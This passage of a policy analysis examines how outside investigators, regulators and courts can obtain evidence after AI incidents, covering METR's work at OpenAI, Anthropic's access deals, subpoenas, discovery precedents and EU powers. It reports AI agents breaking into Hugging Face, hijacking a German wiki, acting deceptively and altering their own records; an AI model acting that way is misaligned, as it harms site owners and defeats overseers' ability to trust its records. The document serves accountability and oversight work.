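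OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the extra data. The investigators had no direct access to its systems and had to request each dataset, so the company could have refused. They ended up with good evidence for the chosen dates. A check that traced messages to their authors suggested that the transcripts covered nearly all the relevant agents, although some agents had altered parts of their own records.

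The investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them a version of the model without the cybersecurity filters that had at first interfered with the work. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. They did find ordinary mistakes, such as one analysis agent leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and another reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one write-up it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive, and a second copy of Sol, asked to review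 the case, suggested that the first copy may have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

A model from another developer would have avoided this conflict, but using one would probably have meant showing OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's system, which OpenAI had good reason to refuse. A capable open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers might have been a reasonable compromise, at least to check a sample of Sol's work.

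Money was a smaller problem. METR is funded by donations, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, and could probably have bought the API credits itself. But it needed OpenAI's permission to get the unfiltered model, the higher limits and the transcripts.

### What OpenAI could remove from the report

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company.

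Wijk and colleagues put a redaction summary statement at the top to tell readers how much these cuts matter. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort and is useful because readers who can't see the missing material still learn whether people who have seen it think it would change the picture. However, it can cover only what the investigators saw, so it doesn't cover records from May, or training data that OpenAI never gave them.

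The investigation was therefore only partly independent in what it could publish. The authors wrote their own conclusions and could disclose the terms they worked under, but the company under investigation decided which evidence the public could read.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its own agreement on September 9, 2026, two weeks after the OpenAI report came out, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. As written, its terms are broader than those of OpenAI's agreement.

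| Test of independence | OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Anthropic, from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI chose the dates; the agreed questions left out training | The investigation covers four incidents and can use transcripts from outside their dates |
| Who selected the evidence? | OpenAI, at first by signs of intrusion and later by a simple search | Unclear, though Anthropic describes METR's access as wide-ranging |
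| Who paid? | No fee, but free API credits | No fee |
| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Anthropic has since said that it cannot veto METR's findings on incidents but can require narrow redactions |

The initial term is eight weeks, compared with two days for the first visit to OpenAI. The two sides can agree to extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

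The investigation was useful before it had properly begun, because preparing for it revealed evidence that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic had found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set that the scan had missed, and those led to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

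Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR. The firings at OpenAI suggest that such permission is worth having in writing. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research places tighter limits on the use of interviews. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against misquotation, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

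If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published anything on the four incidents by early December, and it is unclear whether the two sides have extended the period. METR has published two other pieces of work on Anthropic since September. Neither is an incident investigation, but they show how much the terms between METR and Anthropic can vary within a few weeks.

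Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20, 2026) that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this assessment is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. This time Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that the redactions were extensive and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

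Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster.

Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, over which it had a veto, but cut a great deal from the November assessment, where it had only a right to redact. This is probably because the October review relied entirely on a report Anthropic had written itself, while the November assessment drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews. Deeper access gives investigators more confidential information to protect, so readers may have to take more of a better investigation on trust unless the terms limit what the company can remove.

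On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The company hardware is a sensible precaution, since METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year, though it believes neither exposed sensitive information. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

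Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. The exclusion of privileged information could matter a lot after an incident, because a company's lawyers may be directing the internal inquiry, which may make its frankest analysis of what went wrong privileged. These terms are also unusual. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

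METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, had already provided a precedent for limiting a company's control over the text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence, and METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control over it. METR took no fee and drew its own conclusions, so the assessment was fairly independent by the standards of the field. But the companies still controlled which non-public evidence readers saw, and none of them had to take part.

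### The dependence on goodwill

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They write that these pressures affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

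That footnote is the best evidence for the main argument against relying on voluntary access. An investigator who wants to be invited back needs the company's goodwill, and the company loses little by not inviting them. The investigator therefore has a reason to accept a narrower scope and choose softer words, even if no money changes hands and everyone acts in good faith. Readers can't judge how much this mattered at OpenAI, because they have not seen the earlier drafts.

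The companies also choose their investigators, which experts quoted by CNA regard as a further threat to independence. A company that wanted a lenient investigator could choose one, though there is little sign that OpenAI did so. METR had published a list of demanding questions the day before the agreement, and Mowshowitz, who is critical of the terms OpenAI offered in November, considers all four assessors OpenAI chose to be good picks.

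Defenders of the OpenAI investigation have a strong argument that access by agreement saved time. The investigators arrived 16 days after the end of the period they were examining, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and a contested legal demand would probably have taken longer. The researchers they interviewed also seem to have answered freely. An employee under subpoena, with a lawyer in the room, would be less likely to mention in passing how OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate.

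Wijk and colleagues also argue that the investigation sets a good precedent, and they want to avoid penalising companies for sharing information about incidents. The precedent argument is plausible, and Anthropic's broader agreement two weeks later is consistent with it, although Anthropic had disclosed its first three incidents before the OpenAI report existed. OpenAI's own record is less encouraging, because the well-received August investigation evidently did not persuade the company to disclose everything voluntarily. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. According to The Straits Times, which carried the story, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until the news agency made it public.

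Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promise. In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access for outside evaluators. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of that promise, though he hopes they will be a step towards it.

The case for voluntary access is strongest in the first weeks after an incident, when the developer wants help and its staff are willing to talk, and weakest when the developer wants to avoid a particular question. The OpenAI investigation left out the question of how training had produced the behaviour, and the investigators could not insist on an answer. A public body with subpoena power could at least demand the relevant records, and it would not need OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next case. It might also improve voluntary agreements, since a company that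 expects a legal demand has more reason to offer generous terms first.

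## Compelled production: subpoenas, investigative demands and court discovery

Compelled production means handing over, or making available, existing records or things under a legal order. A developer can challenge the order, but it cannot exclude a question from the investigation just because it would rather not answer. Four forms of compelled production matter after an AI incident.

| Form | Who issues it | What it reaches | How a company can contest it | What follows a refusal |
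|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency subpoena | An official with power under a statute, such as a state attorney general | Documents, and often testimony, that bear on a possible breach of the law | Ask the agency or a court to narrow or cancel it | The agency asks a court to enforce it; disobeying the court is contempt, which can bring fines or jail |
| Civil investigative demand | An agency such as the Federal Trade Commission | The same, plus written answers to questions and, in some statutes, physical objects | Petition the agency, usually within weeks | As for a subpoena |
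| Search warrant | A judge, when police or prosecutors show probable cause of a crime | The items the warrant describes, which officers take themselves | Only afterwards, by asking a court to exclude or return the material | Officers can enter by force, and obstructing them is a crime |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | Either side's lawyers, under the court's rules | Anything relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case | Object, or ask the judge for limits | The judge can order production, impose costs or treat disputed facts as proven |

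The warrant is the most forceful of these and gives the company no warning. But it requires evidence of a crime, and officers who seized a server would still need someone to explain how to run what was on it. In February 2026, French prosecutors searched the Paris offices of the social network X in a criminal investigation that also covers the Grok chatbot. In the United States, the publicly known investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on written demands.

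The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the main US consumer protection agency, explains that its consumer protection staff may use only civil investigative demands, not subpoenas, although news reports called the demands it sent to AI companies in October 2026 subpoenas. Under *§ 57b–1* of the U.S. Code, a demand must state the conduct under investigation and describe each class of material clearly enough for the company to identify it.

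The company then has 20 days, or until the production deadline if that comes sooner, to petition for changes. The commissioners decide the petition themselves, and meanwhile the company must comply with any part it has not challenged. If it still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court for an order, and only disobeying that order counts as contempt. A determined company could probably delay production by several months this way.

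A company that refuses to comply with an FTC demand might only gain time. In 2016 Tracers Information Specialists, a company that dealt in personal information, refused to comply fully with one, citing confidentiality, irrelevance and undue burden, but a federal court in Florida enforced it. National Law Review's *FTC CIDs, Motions to Quash and Properly Preserving Objections* warns that a company that doesn't petition to quash a demand may also lose the right to raise its arguments in court.

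The FTC also has a power closer to neutral fact-finding. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer questions for a study with no law-enforcement purpose, and it can publish parts of what it learns. In 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI. It does not appear to have ordered a similar study of the 2026 incidents.

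### What the 2026 demands asked for

State attorneys general were the first to act. In spring 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI shares responsibility for a shooting at Florida State University. Prosecutors had already read the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists what they then demanded: policies on users' threats and on cooperation with police, organisation charts, and the names of everyone working on ChatGPT. They also demanded "internal training materials", but these are for training staff, and none of the items listed would show why the model answered the gunman as it did.

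In June, New York led 42 attorneys general in subpoenaing OpenAI about its business practices and its effect on users. TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety* lists many topics, including "deep learning models" and model sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users. Those topics are closer to the cause of a model's behaviour, but requesting documents about models is different from requesting the models themselves.

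The Hugging Face break-in prompted a second wave of demands. In August, fifteen states led by Iowa wrote to OpenAI to demand information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, presents the letter as a call for accountability. Such a letter has no legal force, but Alabama, one of the fifteen, followed it with a subpoena on August 20. Alabama published the subpoena's full text, so outsiders know more about this demand than any other.

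The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) gave OpenAI 25 days to answer 16 requests. It demanded all documents on the intrusion and on the test that led to it, as well as the names of everyone involved and of all staff who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing. It also covered OpenAI's safety measures and any other case in which its agents gained unauthorised access to a computer system. METR's investigation at OpenAI had left out both subjects.

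Alabama also wants the answers under oath. Someone at OpenAI must swear that the search was diligent and complete and that the company withheld only privileged material, which it must list. For any document that no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when and why. This would be an improvement on the unsworn assurances that METR's investigators had to accept in August.

California served its own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office said it concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models, but did not publish the requests. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California's lawsuit in November gave the state a second way to obtain the evidence, through discovery.

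The FTC announced its investigation on September 30. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes this as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it has not named. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, and that by early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either developer.

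CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that these demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also lists marketing materials. This suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies promised with what they did, which is how one proves deception. An agency can win such a case without learning why training produced an agent that breaks into other people's systems.

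The testimony will be more formal than METR's interviews with OpenAI's researchers, who had no legal duty to answer. An FTC investigator questions the witness under oath, with only a stenographer and the witness's lawyer present. A witness who refuses to answer needs a legal ground, such as privilege, and the FTC can ask a court to compel an answer. Sworn questioning is most useful with people who would not have talked voluntarily.

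Enforcement agencies are also less neutral than the word "investigation" implies. The Alabama Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" when it announced its inquiry (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September, before his agency had demanded the companies' documents, that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following their instructions and not acting on their own. He may be right, but an investigator who wanted to find the cause would have waited for the documents.

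The FTC's investigation also covers METR. An outside investigator's notes, drafts and correspondence are ordinary documents, so an agency can demand them as it would a developer's. METR may hold material that OpenAI kept out of the public report, including many passages of the agents' written reasoning. The FTC might get this material more quickly from METR than from OpenAI, but doing so could make developers' staff more guarded in later interviews with METR.

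### Whether a demand for documents reaches the weights

No demand whose contents are public specifically mentions weights, checkpoints or model training data. The Alabama subpoena comes closest, because one request seeks "all materials" relating to the pre-release model in the Hugging Face incident. The California and FTC demands might mention them, but their full texts remain confidential.

Read literally, that includes the weights. Alabama borrows its definition of a document from the Federal Rules of Evidence, which define a writing or recording as letters, words, numbers or their equivalent in any form. Weights are numbers in a file. Another instruction requires every earlier version of each document, which on the same reading would include the checkpoints.

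The subpoena's format instructions show that the drafters had emails and memos in mind. OpenAI must convert each document into images of letter-size pages, with a serial number on every page and no more than 1,000 images to a folder. At 1,000 weights a page, a model with a trillion weights would fill a billion pages and a million folders. The subpoena makes exceptions for files that cannot be converted to page images and for databases, which OpenAI must supply in working form with any keys and instructions needed to use them. Alabama could use these exceptions to ask for weights in a usable form, but it would probably have to negotiate the details.

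The FTC's statute is harder to apply. It covers "tangible things", which Congress added in 1994, and "documentary material", which it defines with a list that includes books, records, reports, charts and any "other document". A developer could argue that a file of numbers nobody can read is not a document. That argument looks weak, because the FTC's procedural rules expressly include electronically stored information. Rule 34, the equivalent federal rule for lawsuits, covers data "stored in any medium" from which information can be obtained.

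It is less clear whether weights are also a tangible thing. Two courts disagreed about similar wording in the case of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who copied Goldman Sachs's trading software. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the source code was intangible, so a law on stolen goods did not cover it. In 2018 New York's highest court upheld his conviction under a different law, reasoning that code stored on a drive takes up physical space and is a tangible reproduction. Both courts were interpreting criminal statutes, and neither decision binds a court enforcing an FTC demand. The agency could also avoid the question by demanding the drive.

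The wording therefore probably covers weights, although no court appears to have ruled on this for a frontier model. The agency would still have to show that the weights are relevant to the conduct it is investigating. For the FTC, that conduct is unfair or deceptive practices, so its request would be strongest if the company had made claims to customers about how the model behaves.

### Whether an agency could run its copy

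Section 57b–2 of the U.S. Code sets out what the FTC may do with material it obtains, and nothing in it forbids running a model. An agency custodian takes possession of the material and may copy documents for "official use" by staff. Testing whether a model has the safeguards its developer advertised would seem to count as official use.

Few FTC employees could run such a test, however, and the statute allows only authorised officers and employees to examine the material unless the company consents. The Commission's rules also allow access for consultants who promise in writing to keep the material confidential. The Commission could therefore hire outside specialists, though a developer might argue that the rules exceed the statute.

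The specialists would also need the chips and software to run the model. A useful demand would therefore cover the weights, the developer's software, the agents' tools, the system prompt, the settings, and instructions for running that version.

Running the model on the developer's premises would avoid some of this trouble, but the law only partly allows for it. By default, a company makes its documents available at its principal place of business, where the custodian may inspect and copy them. Powers to enter and test generally come from other statutes. The FTC also can't get new experiments run by demanding a written report on them, because the recipient only has to certify that it has supplied the information it already possesses or knows.

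Whether weights count as documents or tangible things could also matter later. When a case ends, a company can ask for its material back, but the FTC may keep the copies it made of documents. The statute gives no matching power to copy tangible things. The custodian may also pass copies of documents to other federal agencies, and make material available to state and some foreign ones, if they promise confidentiality. If a developer hands over a copy of its weights, several governments could therefore ask for it. These rules are adequate for memos, but they are a good reason to keep the copy of the weights on the developer's own machines.

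### How the New York Times inspected OpenAI's training data

Court discovery has already reached training data. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in New York, alleging that the companies had copied its articles to train their models. Other newspapers brought similar suits. To prove copying, the newspapers' lawyers wanted to search the training data, which OpenAI regards as highly confidential.

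Courts usually deal with this problem through a protective order, which limits who may see disclosed material and what they may do with it. Lawyers and experts can read the most sensitive material, but the newspaper's editors and executives cannot. The judge can punish anyone who breaks the order.

The parties added an inspection protocol in 2024. Authors who were suing OpenAI in San Francisco agreed on similar terms that year, and both arrangements draw on a method that courts had long used for source code in patent cases. It works in this order:

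1. The side that wants to inspect names its lawyers and outside experts. OpenAI can object to an expert, for instance one who works for a competitor.
2. OpenAI loads the data onto a secured computer in a secured room, with no connection to the internet or to unauthorised machines.
3. Visitors identify themselves and leave phones, cameras and their own computers outside.
4. They search the data on the equipment OpenAI provides.
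5. They may take notes but may not copy the training data into them. If they want a passage as evidence, they have to obtain it from OpenAI through its lawyers.

This gave the newspapers far more access to training data than the outside investigators had at OpenAI in August 2026, but it was slow and fragile. In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers wrote to the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching on two virtual machines (simulated computers on OpenAI's servers) when OpenAI engineers erased their programs and results from one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers said it therefore couldn't be used to show where the articles had gone in training.

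The lawyers wrote that they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI replied that it had been making a change the newspapers had requested, on a drive meant only for temporary storage. Whoever was at fault, the experts had to redo about a week's work because the company they were investigating also ran their computers. An investigator should at least be able to keep an encrypted backup, which the developer cannot alter, of search programs and results.

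The sides also argued about how much the newspapers' expert could query the models. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a cap of $15,000 worth of queries at retail prices, after which the newspapers would pay half price. The Times said it needed about $800,000 worth. At $10 per agent run, an incident investigator would get 1,500 runs for $15,000 and would have an 86% chance of never seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 runs. A spending cap can therefore determine what an investigation finds, even when the protocol doesn't limit the questions.

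The longest fight was over users' conversations with ChatGPT. The newspapers wanted to see how often the model reproduced their articles, and in 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The newspapers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that matched, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case.

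Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample in November 2025. She reasoned that even conversations without any newspaper text could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. She also concluded that the sampling, the removal of identifying details and the protective order together gave users enough privacy. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, rejecting the argument that she had to choose the method least intrusive for users.

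OpenAI's proposal would have left the newspapers with the same kind of skewed sample that METR's investigators first received. METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill to get a broader sample, while the newspapers could ask a judge for one. But arguing for it took them months, and the lawyers in the case received the chats of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

### Toyota and the value of a second look

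Experts may disagree even when they have deep access. From 2009, Toyota faced reports of cars speeding up without the driver intending it, some in fatal crashes. The US road safety regulator asked NASA engineers to find out whether the electronic throttle was the cause. They spent about ten months investigating and examined more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software.

Their report, published in February 2011, found no electronic fault that could explain the high-speed cases, but added that the lack of proof did not rule one out. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out that qualification and presented the finding as final.

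Lawyers for injured drivers then obtained the software through discovery. Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that controls machines, examined it with other engineers for about 18 months in a guarded room with no internet connection. In October 2013 he testified in an Oklahoma case over a 2005 Camry that had crashed and killed a passenger, Barbara Schwarz. He told the jury that one corrupted bit of memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open and disabling some of the safeguards meant to catch the failure.

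Barr also explained why NASA might have missed this. NASA believed that the car's main memory could detect and correct such errors, but Barr said the 2005 Camry's memory could not. If he was right, NASA analysed the software competently but relied on wrong information about the hardware. A review of an AI model could fail in the same way if a developer gave investigators the right weights but described the filters around them incorrectly.

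The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. NASA and the plaintiffs' expert, Barr, had answered different questions, so the verdict does not mean that NASA was wrong. NASA looked for proof of a fault that explained the reports, while Barr showed that a fault could have caused this type of crash. Memory corruption leaves no trace after the car restarts, so he could not show that it had happened in Schwarz's car, but a civil jury needs only to find a cause more likely than not. Barr was also a paid expert for one side, although Toyota's lawyers could cross-examine him and call their own experts, and nobody had been able to challenge NASA's report in that way.

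Time and motive probably explain much of the difference. The plaintiffs' team had more time, knew what NASA had already ruled out, and had a strong reason to keep looking after the first approach found nothing. Public investigations rarely get a second team like this. After a serious AI incident, it would be worth giving a second team access to the same evidence.

### Pickett and the conditions on access

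Corey Pickett was charged with murder in New Jersey based partly on results from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample. His lawyers asked to have an expert examine its source code. Cybergenetics, which makes the program, said that the code was a trade secret and that earlier validation studies had shown the program to be reliable. It also said that a reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines.

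Cybergenetics offered an inspection on terms that allowed only handwritten notes and made inspectors liable for $1 million if they mishandled its secrets. Few defence experts could accept that risk. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court instead ordered access to the code and related documents under a protective order. The court noted that reviewers of other DNA programs had found errors that validation had missed, and it doubted that studies by people connected with a program could replace independent examination.

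The judges said a court in such a dispute should weigh whether the request has a rational basis, including support from expert testimony; how specific it is; whether a protective order or similar measure can safeguard the company's property; and anything else particular to the case. These considerations transfer well to AI. Under them, an investigator who asked to compare two named checkpoints to find out when a fault appeared would have a stronger case than one who asked for everything and hoped to find something.

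The comparison with source code is limited. People write code, and an expert can read a line and say that it is wrong. The court relied on this in its reasoning, but nobody can read weights in the same way. A lawyer requesting weights would need an expert to explain which experiments they make possible and why transcripts or queries would not answer the question. The case also involved a defendant's right to a fair trial, which a company suing over a data breach could not invoke.

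### What a company can still withhold

Parties usually object to discovery on grounds of relevance or burden. Federal courts require a request to be proportionate to the needs of the case, taking into account the amount at stake, the importance of the evidence and the cost of providing it. Burden is a weak objection to producing weights, since copying two terabytes takes only hours, but a stronger one to rebuilding a retired system or checking billions of conversations for private details. A dispute over a single wrong answer would probably not justify either of those tasks, even if it were the only way to find the cause of the error.

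Privilege can let a company withhold its own account of what went wrong, which is the document an investigator most wants. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. The related work-product doctrine protects material a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so transcripts and weights do not become privileged when a company sends them to its lawyers.

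Capital One claimed this protection when it refused to give customers who were suing it a report on a 2019 data breach, which had exposed information on about 100 million people in the United States. The bank's law firm had hired the security company Mandiant to investigate the breach. But Mandiant was already under contract to the bank for this kind of work, and the bank had first paid for the investigation from a business budget. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

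In *In re Capital One* (2020), a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to produce the report, and a district judge agreed. They held that Capital One would have commissioned much the same report even without the threat of a lawsuit. An AI developer that has its usual safety team investigate an incident and uses the findings to fix its models would be in a similar position.

The ruling may have made such reports rarer. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and technical investigators who handle data breaches, and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a full report, or to leave out recommendations, for fear that an opponent would obtain the report. If one company is compelled to disclose its honest analysis, others have a reason not to write one. For AI incidents, it would be safer to require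 developers to keep the raw evidence so that investigators can repeat the analysis.

Settlements can keep the findings from the public. Toyota settled the Oklahoma case before the jury decided on punitive damages, and did not disclose the amount. Barr's testimony became public because the case had gone to trial, but his much longer written report stayed confidential. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by families who blamed chatbots for harm to their children, including deaths. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury will hear the evidence in those cases.

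A court ruling made before a settlement stays on the record afterward. Authors who sued Anthropic over its training data settled for $1.5 billion in 2025, but a judge had already found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The public might never have learned this without the lawsuit. Outside investigators still have no right to the documents behind such a finding, because protective orders usually restrict them to the case in which they were produced. FTC investigations can leave even less on the record. They are generally confidential until the agency files a complaint, and the agency is barred from publishing findings in a form that reveals a trade secret.

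Foreign laws can restrict companies from handing over evidence held abroad. American demands usually cover everything in a company's possession, custody or control, and Alabama's demand to OpenAI covers documents wherever they are stored. The FTC can also serve demands on companies in other countries. But China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies data stored in China without official permission. If one of DeepSeek's models caused harm in the United States, an American court could order the company to produce its training records, and without that permission the company would have to break one country's law or the other's. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that such a foreign ban does not remove a court's power to order production, but that judges should weigh the other country's interests.

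Foreign victims of American models are better placed to obtain evidence. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets people involved in a foreign court case ask an American judge to order a person or company in the judge's district to produce evidence. The operators of the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents hijacked could sue in Germany and use the statute to seek transcripts from OpenAI in San Francisco, though the judge would have discretion to refuse.

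## Statutory rights to enter, inspect and test a model

Statutory inspection is a legal power to enter a place, examine what is there or run tests on it. Under compelled production, the company searches its own files and hands over what matches the request. By contrast, an inspector chooses what to look at, can follow up at once on anything unexpected, and can produce new evidence by running tests. In the health chatbot example, a subpoena could obtain the grader's code and past scores, but an inspector with a right to test could also have the grader score new answers.

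### The transport safety board's powers

People who want an investigation body for AI usually point to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes and other transport accidents to find their causes. It doesn't write safety rules or punish anyone for an accident, so it mainly needs the law to give it access.

Two sections of title 49 of the US Code provide most of it. Section 1113 lets the Board summon witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country, and ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena that someone disobeys. Section 1134 lets its staff go and look for themselves:

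- After showing credentials and a written notice, they may enter property where an accident happened or where wreckage lies, and do anything necessary to investigate.
- During reasonable hours, they may inspect any record, process, control or facility related to the investigation, which can include a factory far from the crash.
- They may test aircraft, engines, vehicles, track and other parts. They must preserve the evidence as far as feasible and avoid disrupting transport services unnecessarily.
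- The Board alone decides which tests to run, who runs them and who may watch.

Control over testing would probably matter most in an AI investigation. In August 2026 the outside investigators at OpenAI could not query the main model involved because the company had deactivated it. Under an equivalent of section 1134, they could have decided to restart it in isolation and chosen which experiments to run. The Board's rules also make sensible use of a manufacturer's knowledge by letting its engineers, but not its lawyers, take part under the Board's direction.

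Congress would have to adapt the wording, because the damage from an AI accident can be in one place and the evidence in another. The Hugging Face break-in damaged Hugging Face's systems, but the weights and most of the transcripts were on OpenAI's. A right to enter the scene of the accident would have taken investigators to Hugging Face, so the right to inspect related records, processes and facilities is more useful to copy.

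### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate access rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and national authorities supervise most of them. General-purpose models are the kind behind products like ChatGPT, and the European Commission supervises their developers through its AI Office.

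For high-risk systems, Article 74(12) of the EU AI Act gives national authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets, as far as their work requires. This can include remote access through an API or other technical means. Under Article 74(13), an authority can get source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. Neither paragraph mentions weights.

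Datasets are easier to get than code, which suits systems that learn their behaviour from data. General EU product law also lets authorities make unannounced inspections, which they can carry out remotely for AI. Most of this will not help investigators soon, because a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus moves the main high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

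The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can compel developers to produce the documentation they must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance.

Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can ask for access through an API or other suitable technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A serious incident could prompt an evaluation, although the Act does not make finding the cause a separate purpose of evaluation.

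Article 92 does not name weights either. Its phrase "other technical means" seems broad enough to cover an interface through which experts could read activations or fine-tune a copy of the model on the developer's servers. A demand for a copy of the weights would be harder to defend, because the Commission can evaluate the model without possessing it.

A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

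These articles do not let the Commission enter a developer's offices. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, Commission inspectors can enter the premises of the largest online platforms and demand explanations of their algorithms. Article 92 leaves the working arrangements, including the role of outside experts, to separate Commission rules. No completed evaluation appears to be public yet, so it is hard to judge how much access the AI Office will insist on.

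### Britain's regulator and its testing institute

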